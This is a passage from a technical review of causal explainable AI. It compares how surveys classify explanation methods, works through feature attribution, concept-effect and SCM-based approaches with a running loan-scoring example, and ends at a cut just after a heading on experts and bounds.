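Only three papers take the second perspective. The review is based on 51 publications, and Carloni's thesis, *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), describes the search that found them. The search covered four databases (Scopus, IEEE Xplore, Web of Science and the ACM Guide to Computing Literature) and required a word beginning with "causal", a word beginning with "expla", a general term such as "machine learning", and either "XAI", "explainable AI" or "explainable artificial intelligence".

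The last requirement matters most because researchers who study the insides of language models usually use the term "interpretability", and papers that use only that word do not match, however many interventions they report. A biologist who used a model to find a causal hypothesis might not write "explainable AI" either. Finding only three papers is therefore weak evidence that such work is rare.

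### Sorting methods by what they change

Later schemes give more weight to where an explanation method intervenes. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) divides causal post-hoc methods by the access they need. The black-box methods are feature attribution and counterfactual interventions, which only require running the model. White-box methods require the model's parameters. They include causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect passes through a given part of the network, and probing, which tests what information can be read from the network's activations.

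This review also describes a causal version of SHAP, in which the model's inputs are the causes of its output. Identifying which inputs matter in this sense doesn't require knowing how they affect one another. SHAP is therefore classed as causal here, although it still has no model of the world.

Mueller and colleagues (2024, revised in 2025), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, cover only the internals of neural networks. They sort research by mediator, the component or direction through which an input affects the output, and by the method used to search for it. They object that many earlier studies never define the causal units they are looking for and that each tests its results in its own way, which makes methods hard to compare.

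The newest scheme comes from *Causal Post-hoc XAI*, a systematic review by Bjøru, Langseth, Strümke and Bach published in the journal *Machine Learning* in July 2026. It covers causally motivated post-hoc methods, so it leaves out models simple enough to understand directly. It has one category for observational methods and two for causal ones, which Bjøru (2026) defines in the thesis *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI*. Internally causal methods measure the direct effect of a model's input features on its output. Externally causal methods measure the effect of real-world concepts, which affect the output only through the input features.

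*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) lays out the chain of causes behind this distinction:

background terms → concepts → data features → prediction

In a photograph of a face, age and grey hair are both concepts, and age affects grey hair. Both affect the pixels, which determine the prediction. An internally causal method changes the pixels, while an externally causal method changes age and lets the hair change as a result. For the lender, the concepts are the applicant's real income and savings, and the data features are the numbers in the two fields. An internally causal method would show that income has no effect on the score, while an externally causal one would show an effect if income causes savings.

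The photograph example requires more than the loan example because nobody can directly set "age" in a grid of pixels. Bjøru and colleagues therefore need a causal model of the concepts and a generator that redraws the picture to match them. The generator must leave everything else in the picture unchanged, such as the background, and the concepts must be independent of whatever the vocabulary omits. Otherwise the explanation would attribute to age a change caused by something outside the vocabulary.

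### Direct and total effects

Bjøru, Langseth, Strümke and Bach regard externally causal methods as the more promising kind. One argument for this view, from Bjøru and colleagues' framework paper, is that a direct effect depends on which concepts the explanation happens to include.

Suppose that income causes savings, and that an explanation of the lender's decisions includes only income. Two extra units of income add 4 to the score, and the whole effect counts as direct because the explanation includes no variable between income and the score. If the explanation also includes savings, the total effect is still 4, but the direct effect of income falls to 0 and the indirect effect becomes 4.

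The argument is strongest for images and text, which have no natural list of concepts. The lender's model has two fields, and these are the only concepts needed to explain what the program does with its inputs. An auditor checking whether the formula uses income needs the direct effect, which is 0. Income's total effect also depends on the causal model, and it is 0 instead of 4 if family wealth explains both income and savings.

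Bjøru and colleagues tested their approach on classifiers trained with CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "attractive". One classifier predicted the "attractive" label. They estimated how often adding makeup would change its prediction for young women without makeup whom it had classed as not attractive. In their causal model, makeup also affects whether a person appears to have arched eyebrows or a pointy nose.

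| How the estimate treats makeup | Probability that the verdict changes |
|---|---|
| Makeup changes and every other concept stays the same | 0.353 |
| Makeup changes and the concepts it affects may change too | 0.410 |
| Range over all SCMs that fit the same graph and data | 0.401 to 0.442 |

The first estimate lies below the whole range, so ignoring the links between concepts understates the effect of makeup if the graph is right. That is a big assumption, because Bjøru and colleagues built the graph by looking for dependence between the labels and had a language model help decide which way each arrow should point. They acknowledge that the link behind one arrow, from gender to smiling, might instead come from how people selected the photographs.

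The same photographs also trained the classifier, the generator and part of the causal model, so a misleading pattern in them could affect all three. Not every question has a range as narrow as the one for makeup. Bjøru and colleagues note that when the observed case is rare, two SCMs that both fit the data can give opposite explanations of the same model, each with complete certainty.

### Where the schemes place five methods

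Five methods show how far the surveys differ: a saliency map, SHAP, a counterfactual explanation, a concept effect and activation patching. A concept effect is the change in a model's output when a concept changes, such as the presence of an object in an image. Activation patching replaces an activation inside a network with one from another run and measures how the output changes. Entries in italics follow from a survey's definitions or search rules; the surveys make the other placements themselves.

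| Survey | Saliency map | SHAP | Counterfactual explanation | Concept effect | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moraffah and colleagues | Conventional | Conventional | Causal, based on examples | Causal, based on examples | *Causal, model components* |
| Xu and colleagues | *Conventional* | Conventional | Causal, post-hoc | Causal, deep networks | *Causal, deep networks* |
| Chou and colleagues | *Not causal* | *Not causal* | Main subject, but without a causal basis | *Outside* | *Outside* |
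| Carloni and colleagues | *Criticised, or a source of hypotheses* | *Criticised, or a source of hypotheses* | Causality as a basis | *Causality as a basis* | *Mostly missed by the search* |
| *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* | *Not causal* | Black-box, in a causal version | Black-box | *Black-box* | *White-box* |
| Mueller and colleagues | Outside | Outside | *Outside* | *Only as a direction inside the network* | Main subject |
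| Bjøru | *Internally causal* | *Internally causal or observational* | *Internally causal, unless it uses a model of the world* | Externally causal | *Outside* |

The 2020 surveys separate SHAP from counterfactual explanations, but both methods run the model on altered inputs, and neither requires a theory of how people come to have savings. For the rejected applicant, the nearest approved input leaves income unchanged, and the simplest version of SHAP gives income a score of 0. Bjøru's definitions therefore group the two methods together, although some versions of SHAP fill in missing features from observed correlations and so count as observational. A counterfactual explanation becomes externally causal if it accounts for what else would change along with income.

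Surveys also classify saliency maps differently, for a similar reason. A basic saliency map uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one pixel changed slightly and the rest stayed fixed. By Bjøru's definition, this is a direct causal effect, though a very local one. Moraffah and colleagues place saliency maps at the level of association because they cannot show what the model would do in a substantially different situation.

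Concept effects are harder to classify, partly because the term covers different measurements. Moraffah and colleagues discuss one of these, the causal concept effect, alongside counterfactual explanations because computing it involves generating altered examples. Xu and colleagues group it with methods for deep networks because it explains a network's predictions.

Another method, TCAV, trains a simple classifier to find the direction in a network's activations that represents a concept. It then reports the share of images for which a small step in that direction would raise the model's score for a class. Bjøru and colleagues compared TCAV with their own measure on the "attractive" classifier, using people it had classified as not attractive. TCAV gave arched eyebrows a score of 0.995 for women and 0.977 for men, which suggests that the concept is very important. But redrawing young people's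 faces with arched eyebrows changed the classification for only 3.4% of the women and 0.3% of the men.

These results are compatible because TCAV counts every increase in the score, however small, while the other measure counts only changes in the predicted class. The interventions also differ. TCAV estimates the effect of a small change inside the network, which makes it close to the methods that Mueller and colleagues survey, whereas Bjøru and colleagues change the input image.

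Activation patching is the largest gap in the surveys' coverage. The 2020 schemes could clearly include it among methods that intervene on a network's components, but they mostly discuss networks that classify or generate images or play games. Many researchers were already studying the internals of language models in 2020, but causal interventions on them were new. Chou and colleagues concentrate on counterfactual algorithms that work with any model, which excludes activation patching because it needs access to activations. It also has no clear place in Bjøru's two causal categories, since an activation is neither an input feature nor a fact about the world.

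Mueller and colleagues leave the opposite gap by leaving out input attribution. A developer can learn from their survey how to look for the part of a network that represents savings, but a rejected applicant who wants to know which field on the form led to the refusal would need one of the other surveys. Of these schemes for sorting explanation methods, only Moraffah and colleagues' has a category for fairness, though any of the methods could help show why a model treats two groups differently.

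## The view that a prediction is explained by attributing it to the model's inputs

A loan applicant may want to know which field on the form led the lender's program to refuse them. Feature attribution can be used to give each field a score. Many causal surveys treat this as a weak kind of explanation, but its users can defend it with strong arguments, many of them causal.

The program made the decision. However people come to have savings, the score of 12 came from applying a formula to two numbers, so an explanation of the score should describe what the formula does with them. The formula is also open to experiment. For an input u, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, write the individual causal effect of setting one feature x_i to the value α as

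ICE = y_{x_i = α}(u) − y(u)

The causal effect of a change is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, but a researcher can get both from a program by running it twice, without first drawing a causal graph of the world.

Attributions can expose faults that accuracy scores hide. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted unseen newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. Their attributions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". In the training data, 99% of the posts containing "Posting" were in the atheism group. A second classifier, trained without many of these misleading words, did worse on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but better on new web pages about religion (69.0%, against 57.3% for the first). A developer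 who looked only at the newsgroup test would have chosen the wrong classifier. People without machine learning expertise were good at picking the better one after seeing explanations of both.

### Gradients and saliency maps

The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂f/∂x_i. For the lender's formula, it is 0 for income and 4 for savings. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced saliency maps, which need only one backward pass through the network to compute the gradient of a class's score with respect to each pixel.

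A gradient is a rate, and multiplying it by the feature's value gives that feature's share of the score, here 4·3 = 12 for savings. This works for a linear formula but can fail for others. Suppose the lender caps the score at 20, which an applicant reaches with savings of 5. For an applicant with savings of 6, a small change in savings doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0 and savings get no credit, although they are the only reason the score is high.

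### LIME

LIME avoids this problem by making larger changes. Ribeiro and colleagues' procedure has five steps.

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed. A list of ones and zeros, z′, records which parts the copy z still has.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output f(z).
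4. Give each copy a weight π(z) that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The term Ω(g) penalises complicated explanations. The weights of the parts in g are the attributions.

For the lender, removing a field can mean replacing its value with the average, 0. Keeping or replacing each of the two fields gives four possible copies. The two that keep savings score 12 and the two that replace it score 0, whether or not income is present. The best fit is g = 12·z′₂, which attributes 12 to savings and 0 to income.

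Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models small enough that they knew which features mattered, and LIME found more than 90% of those features. They also note that removing image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is in every patch, and that no weighted sum will describe a model well if its output curves sharply near the input.

### Integrated gradients

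Another way round the capped score is to average the gradient over a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline x′ that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image, and move in a straight line from there to the real input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

With the average applicant as the baseline, savings rise from 0 to 6. The gradient is 4 for the first five-sixths of that increase and 0 after that, so its average is 10/3. The attribution to savings is therefore 6·(10/3) = 20, which is the whole score.

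Sundararajan and colleagues argue for this method from axioms because they found that experiments could not separate a bad attribution method from a bad model. Deleting the highest-scoring pixels and watching the prediction change seems a fair test, for example, but the prediction may change only because the network has never seen an image with holes in it. They therefore list properties that any attribution should have:

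- **Completeness**: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- **Dummy**: a feature that the function does not depend on gets 0.
- **Implementation invariance**: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- **Linearity**: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.
- **Symmetry**: two features with interchangeable roles and equal values, in both the input and the baseline, get equal attributions.

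Implementation invariance matters because attributions could otherwise carry information about the network's architecture, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains. A theorem from economics, originally about sharing the cost of a project, shows that the only methods with the first four properties are those that integrate gradients along a path from the baseline, or average over several such paths. Among methods that use a single path, only the one that uses a straight line also satisfies symmetry.

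### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, average over several paths. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their real values one at a time, and credit each feature with the change it makes. The result can depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders:

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have their real values. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in S come before feature i. With two features there are two orders. In both, income adds 0 and savings add 12, so the averages are again 0 and 12.

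Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule for dividing v that satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied a related result to explanations that take the form of a sum,

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φ_i · z′_i

This form covers LIME and several other methods. Lundberg and Lee require that the sum match the prediction and that missing features get 0. They also require consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall. Only Shapley values meet all three conditions, so LIME with its usual weights must break at least one. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that repair it. For a copy that keeps k of M parts, the weight is

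(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from M. With these weights and no penalty for complexity, LIME's regression returns Shapley values. This is Kernel SHAP, one of the methods in the SHAP software.

The table shows the results of three of the methods on small examples, with a baseline of 0 for both features. Each pair gives the first feature's credit, then the second's.

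| Model and input | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's formula, 4·x₂, at (2, 3) | 0, 12 | 0, 12 | 0, 12 |
| The same, capped at 20, at (2, 6) | 0, 0 | 0, 20 | 0, 20 |
| Product, x₁·x₂, at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Lower of x₁ and x₂, at (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |

In the third row, gradient × input assigns 2 units of credit for an output of 1. In the last row, an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first feature because its value is the lower of the two all along the straight path. Shapley values split the credit because neither feature raises the output until the other is present. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". The axioms single out one method only after someone has decided whether to follow one path or average over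 many.

### The charge that attribution finds only correlations

Moraffah and colleagues, who make this charge, themselves describe LIME as feeding altered inputs to the model, and those alterations are interventions.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues object more narrowly that LIME relies on regression, and that regression mainly captures correlations. This would be right if LIME used the lender's records. The formula ignores income, but among past applicants each unit of income goes with half a unit of savings, so a regression of the score on income alone has a slope of 2. LIME's regression, however, uses data from an experiment. LIME chooses at random which fields to remove, so no fact about the applicants can act as a confounder. Medical researchers assign treatments at random for the same reason, and they too can use regression to estimate the effect.

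Gradients also pass this test. Chattopadhyay and colleagues show that a gradient is the limit of an individual causal effect divided by the size of the change in the input, as that change approaches zero. The exceptions are the observational versions of SHAP, which can assign a nonzero attribution to a field that the program never uses.

The charge describes many models more accurately. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. Snow is only correlated with wolves in the training photographs, but it has a causal effect on the classifier's prediction, which LIME's explanations revealed. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number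 who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The experiment did not include a sound classifier for comparison, so it cannot show whether explanations reduce trust only in bad models.

### Real features and model inputs

Janzing and colleagues give the reply to the charge a formal basis by distinguishing a person's real features from the numbers that the algorithm receives. In their causal graph, the real features may affect one another in any way. Each real feature has an arrow to its own number, and each number has an arrow to the output Y.

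Now set the numbers in some group T to chosen values x_T. This cuts the arrows from the real features to those numbers and changes nothing else. The remaining numbers still copy the real features of whoever applies, so they keep their usual joint distribution, including any correlations among themselves. The average output is therefore

E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

where the average on the right is over the ordinary distribution of the remaining features, without conditioning on x_T. For the lender, typing an income of 2 into every application gives an average score of 4·E[X2] = 0. Applicants whose income really is 2 still average 4. The equation gives 0 whether income causes savings or family wealth causes both.

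This average can serve as v(S) in the Shapley formula. Lundberg and Lee originally defined v(S) by conditioning on the known features and used the unconditional average as an approximation, which has since become the usual choice. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports that the most popular SHAP software uses the unconditional average and that Lundberg and colleagues later recommended it for its causal interpretation.

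The argument works only when Y is the program's output. Whitehouse and colleagues also study the use of SHAP to explain an outcome in the world. They replace the program with the true average outcome for people with given features, which analysts have to estimate from data. If the outcome is whether people repay their loans, the formula looks the same, but its causal interpretation is no longer guaranteed, because typing a different income into a form does not change whether anyone repays.

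### The average causal effect of an input neuron

The score that Chattopadhyay and colleagues give an input neuron x_i is the average output when x_i is set to α, minus a baseline. To avoid running the network on the whole dataset for every α, they approximate the first term:

E[y | do(x_i = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ · Tr( ∇²f(μ) · Cov )

Here μ contains the average of each input, except that the entry for x_i is α. Cov contains the covariances of the inputs, with those involving x_i set to 0. The second term corrects for curvature. In one test on images of handwritten digits, the fast method for computing this took 0.04 seconds, compared with 3.04 seconds for the exact calculation.

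Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that averaging removes a bias in integrated gradients. Take the model y = a·b with a baseline of 2 for both inputs. If a is 3, integrated gradients give it 3.5 when b is 5 and 51 when b is 100. They find this misleading because a has the same value both times. But raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output in the first case and 100 in the second, so its effect on the individual prediction does differ. Their own score estimates a different quantity, the effect of a averaged over all values of b. That average can hide effects on individual predictions. If a and b both average 0, the score is 0 for both inputs at every value, even when a = 2 and b = 3 and the output is 6.

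Another of their comparisons used sequences in which only the first three numbers determined the class. Their method gave the third number no credit, but integrated gradients gave it some. Replacing the first number with random noise changed 1,956 of a million predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that correlations between the inputs had biased integrated gradients. However, integrated gradients depend only on the network, the input and the baseline, and by the dummy axiom they give 0 to an input that never affects the network's output. More likely, the third number affects the output somewhere between the baseline and the real sequence, but too weakly to change a prediction.

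Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that the inputs do not cause one another, though they may share a common cause. For images, they point out that someone can paint over part of a picture without changing the neighbouring pixels. Under Janzing and colleagues' distinction, the assumption also holds for the lender's form, because changing the number in the income field does not change the number in the savings field, even if the applicant's actual income affects their savings.

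The assumption fails for programs that feed their outputs back in as inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied one that predicted an aircraft's path step by step and used each prediction as part of the next input. They had to simulate the rest of the flight after every intervention, but all the causal links they needed were still inside the program.

### Attribution methods in 2026

The field now has dozens of attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey from July 2026, describe them by five choices:

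- what it means for a feature to be absent;
- which baseline to compare with;
- which path to follow from the baseline;
- how to alter the input;
- which quantity to preserve when passing credit back through a network.

Changing the baseline can change an attribution completely. For the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), integrated gradients split the credit equally if the baseline is (0, 0), but give it all to the second feature if the baseline is (1, 0), because only the second feature differs from that baseline. Each answer is correct for its own baseline. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, and a proof that no method can have every property that seems desirable. They propose a checklist of ten items for researchers to report, including the baseline, what it means for a feature to be absent,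 and the number of samples. They consider attribution for large language models largely an open problem, partly because the same prompt can produce different answers and partly because it is unclear whether credit should go to word fragments, phrases or whole documents.

Sarpong and Commey call most attributions "associational", although they describe filling in missing features from their ordinary distribution as a hard intervention. They also report that Janzing and colleagues' causal reading requires the user to specify the causal graph correctly, but Janzing and colleagues separated real features from inputs so that the user wouldn't have to.

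Their practical warnings are sounder. They object to statements such as "increasing feature i by 1 unit would change the prediction by φ_i units". In the lender example, savings have an attribution of 12, but one more unit of savings adds only 4 to the prediction, because 12 is the effect of the whole difference from the average applicant. Like Weinberg and colleagues, they also warn against confusing the model with the phenomenon. Snow determined the wolf classifier's answers, but it does not make an animal a wolf.

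### What attribution leaves out

Attribution does not measure how features affect one another in the world. Every method in the table gives income a score of 0, whether or not a better-paid job would increase the applicant's savings.

*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) extends the average causal effect to inputs that affect one another by splitting it into direct and indirect parts. The indirect part is the change in output when the feature stays at its baseline but the features it influences take the values they would have had if it had changed. For income, calculating this part requires the savings equation, which can't be learned by experimenting on the lender's program.

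## The view that explanation requires a causal model of the world

The savings equation is a claim about how people behave, and many causal researchers think an explanation of a loan decision is incomplete without it. Pearl (2018) gives the basic argument in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. The question "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is counterfactual because it is about what would have happened without the aspirin. Answering it requires structural equations, or at least some knowledge of their properties, and observed data supply neither. Pearl concludes that a system that only fits data cannot reason about explanations, however sophisticated the quantity it optimises.

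This argument is about events in the world. A model's output differs from these because the equations that produced it are stored in a computer. Beckers (2022) therefore argues in *Causal Explanations and XAI* that feature attribution suits people who want to understand or audit the model itself, while people who intend to act on an explanation also need a causal model of the world, since changing one real feature can change others.

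Beckers gives the example of a bank that grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit, and customers with savings above 1,000,000 rent a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box gets a loan, so a model trained on the bank's records could learn to predict approval from the box alone. Its predictions would be correct for existing customers, but renting a box would not get anyone a loan.

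Even an explanation based on the right causal model can mislead. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000, and qualifies for a loan with a total of 250,000. If the bank says that this income and deposit are enough, the applicant may feel free to spend 20,000 of the savings. Their total then falls to 150,000, and the bank refuses the loan. Beckers proposes that an explanation should also name the variables that people must not change for it to hold, in this case savings.

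### Karimi's six questions and two theorems

Karimi goes further than Beckers and argues that every question in explainable AI is causal. On this view, researchers disagree about explanations because they neglect the ground truth, which is the causal model of whatever system the question is about. Karimi sorts the field's questions into six types, two for each level of Pearl's ladder.

| Subject | Questions | Level |
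|---|---|---|
| Data | What explains the distribution of the data? What underlying factors generate it? | Association |
| Model | How does the model turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? | Intervention |
| Decision | Why did the model make this decision? Why would a different input have changed it? | Counterfactual |

Karimi calls an answer "accurate and complete" if it is exactly what the true SCM predicts, and proves two theorems about such answers.

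The *sufficiency* theorem states that anyone who has the true SCM can answer all six questions if the causal graph has no loops, there are no unmeasured confounders and the background variables are well defined. In the proof, the equations and the distribution of the background terms determine how the data are distributed. Replacing an equation gives the effect of an intervention, and following the equations from input to output shows how the model works. Abduction, action and prediction give the counterfactuals.

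The *necessity* theorem states that an SCM with a wrong equation, or a wrong distribution for its background terms, gives a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions. Karimi argues by contradiction, supposing that a wrong SCM answers all six correctly. A wrong SCM that matches the data could still differ from the true SCM about an intervention, and one that matches on interventions too could still differ about a counterfactual. To conclude that a wrong SCM must give a wrong answer somewhere, Karimi assumes that the six questions form a "separating family", meaning that any two different SCMs under consideration give different answers to at least one of them.

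### How much the theorems prove

The necessity theorem follows immediately from that assumption. If two different SCMs disagree on some question, and the true one is right by definition, then the other is wrong. But the assumption does not hold for SCMs in general. Suppose that U is distributed symmetrically around 0 and the savings equation becomes X2 = 0.5·X1 − U for everyone. The applicant with income 2 and savings 3 now has U = −2 instead of 2, but with an income of 4 their savings would still have been 4. Every question about income, savings or the score has the same answer as before, because the only change is that U now measures extravagance instead of thrift. Karimi defends the assumption by pointing to graphs that differ in the direction of an arrow, which an intervention can distinguish, but these two SCMs have the same graph.

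Counting such SCMs as the same would repair the theorem, but it would still apply only to someone who wants to answer all six questions. A lender who wants to know the average effect of raising everyone's income needs a causal graph and suitable data, but not the equation that determines each person's savings. Karimi accepts that the causal knowledge required depends on the purpose, and that explanations based on correlation may be enough to detect patterns or biases.

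Karimi also anticipates the objection that the argument is tautological, and compares the true SCM to the Bayes optimal classifier, which has the lowest error that any classifier could achieve. Researchers rarely have access to this classifier, but it defines what they are trying to approximate. The true SCM can define a goal in the same way, but the comparison gives less support to Karimi's further hope that a causal ground truth will provide a measure of progress. Researchers can test a classifier on new labelled cases, but they cannot test a claim about what one person would have saved on a different income.

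The sufficiency theorem is sound, but an explanation method that has an SCM won't necessarily use it. *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models* (Zečević, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) showed that existing methods can fail to give causal explanations even when given an SCM. Its main example was CXPlain, whose creators had presented it as causal.

Neither theorem shows that questions about a model require an SCM of the world. Both refer to the "data-generating process", which suggests the world, but Karimi also allows the SCM of a network and describes research on networks' internals as a successful case of causal discovery. For the lender's program, the formula f = 4·X2 is the whole SCM and a complete answer to how inputs become outputs. Karimi warns in the proof that a hidden common cause of the inputs and the output could distort the answer, but this is a danger only for someone who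 has the records of past decisions and cannot run the program.

The theorems therefore support a weaker claim: answering a question requires a causal model of the system the question is about. Savings matter to an explanation of the income field only if the question includes what happens to people when their income changes.

### The effect of a concept on a prediction

For images, it is harder to keep the world out of the explanation. A loan form has an income field to edit, but a photograph has no "bicycle" field. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

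CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is an image, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise. The averages depend on the process that turns concepts into images, which could be ordinary photography or someone pasting a bicycle into a picture.

The do-operator removes confounding. Suppose cars and bicycles often appear together in the training photographs, but the classifier has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Photographs with cars will still get higher bicycle scores on average, because more of them contain bicycles. Editing the cars out would show that they have no effect on the scores. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* raises the same problem with earlier causal methods, which assume no unmeasured confounding between the features and the predictions. This assumption fails when the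 features are concepts instead of pixels.

Goyal and colleagues tested the idea on a network that classified pictures of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, and gave the same answer when the researchers recoloured a bar. The CaCE of colour was therefore 0, but TCAV, which looks for a concept's direction inside the network, gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0.

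Real photographs are harder to edit. To measure the effect of gender on a classifier that recognises doctors, a researcher would have to replace each man with a woman in the same clothes and position. Goyal and colleagues approximate such edits with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into a code and redraws them. The autoencoder draws two pictures from the same code, one with the concept and one without. But it learns from the classifier's training photographs, so it may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle if the two often appear together there. Goyal and colleagues say their method probably reduces confounding without removing it.

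CaCE also leaves out effects that pass through other concepts, because an intervention in its SCM changes one concept and leaves the others unchanged. If the lender used this definition, the effect of income on the score would be 0, even if income causes savings.

### Letting other concepts change too

Bjøru and colleagues' framework, published in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* in February 2026, includes these indirect effects. It measures the *probability of sufficiency*, which is the probability that changing a concept would have been enough to change the classifier's output.

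For one picture, let c′ be the concept's new value, D the concepts that it affects, and r the concepts that it does not affect. The probability that the verdict would have been y′ is

Σ_d P(D = d | do(C = c′), this picture) · 1[h(α(c′, d, r, w)) = y′]

Here h is the classifier, and α is the generator, which redraws the picture from its concepts and a record w of everything else in it. The last factor is 1 if the classifier labels the redrawn picture y′, and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the probabilities of the possible changes to the other concepts for which the redrawn picture gets a different label.

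In one example, an age classifier correctly classified a woman as young. In the causal model, age affects grey hair and glasses. When the generator made her old without adding either, the classifier still classified her as young, but it classified her as old when the generator also added grey hair, glasses or both. The probability of sufficiency was therefore the chance that she would have had at least one of them if she had been old, which was 0.121. A method that keeps all other concepts fixed uses only the picture without grey hair or glasses, so it gives 0.

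For the whole group of people classified as young, the causal links mattered much less, because making people look old was usually enough by itself. The probability was 0.972 with the links and 0.966 without them.

Other results from the framework hardly depend on the causal model. Giving people grey hair changed the classifier's output from young to old for 58% of men but only 18% of women, which might lead a developer to check the classifier for bias. Grey hair affects no other concept in the causal model, so the estimate relies mainly on the generator, which can also cause errors. The photographs have only two age labels, so the generator may make someone who is nearly old look slightly older or younger when it changes their hair. The explanation would then attribute to hair a change caused by age.

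### Why data leave several graphs possible

The main objection to these methods is that people seldom know the causal graph. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on the field's open problems, gives this as the reason there are so few causal approaches to explanation.

Two variables are enough to show the difficulty. Let income be normally distributed with variance 2, and let savings be X2 = 0.5·X1 + U, where U is normal with variance 1.5. Savings then have a variance of 0.25·2 + 1.5 = 2, and their covariance with income is 0.5·2 = 1. Now suppose that savings cause income instead, perhaps through interest payments:

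X1 = 0.5·X2 + U′

If savings have variance 2 and U′ has variance 1.5, then income has variance 2 and the covariance is again 1. Since the averages are all 0, these numbers determine a normal distribution, so both models predict the same records. Yet giving everyone an income of 2 would raise the average score to 4 in the first model and leave it at 0 in the second. Pearl explains that a graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, and that observed data cannot test a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables.

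A third variable can help distinguish causal structures. In the chain A → B → C and the fork A ← B → C, A and C are correlated but become independent once B is known. In the collider A → B ← C, A and C are independent but become correlated once B is known. Suppose that thrift and inheritance both raise savings but are otherwise unrelated. Among people with high savings, those who inherited nothing will tend to be thriftier. Data can therefore distinguish a collider from a chain or a fork, but not a chain from a fork. Graphs that imply the same independences, as the chain and the fork do, form a Markov equivalence class.

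Constraint-based discovery uses these patterns. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, describe the steps of the best-known method, the PC algorithm:

1. Start with a line between every pair of variables, and remove it if the two are independent given some set of the others.
2. Find the colliders, and draw their arrows.
3. Add any arrows that are needed to avoid creating a loop or another collider.

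The lines that remain without arrows could point either way. The algorithm also assumes *faithfulness*, meaning that independence never arises by coincidence. If income raised savings in one way and lowered them by the same amount in another, income and savings would be uncorrelated, and the algorithm would wrongly remove the line between them. A hidden common cause can also cause errors.

Score-based discovery searches for the graph with the highest score. One common score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

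log P(D | G) − (k/2) · log N

where P(D | G) is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of graph G, k is the number of parameters and N is the number of records. The second term penalises complicated graphs. The two models of income and savings fit equally well and have equally many parameters, so they tie however many records the lender collects.

Stronger assumptions can distinguish between the two causal directions. If the equations are linear but the background terms are not normally distributed, only one direction leaves a residual that is independent of the supposed cause. An experiment that raised the incomes of randomly chosen people would be more convincing, because it would not depend on the shape of a distribution.

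### Experts and bounds

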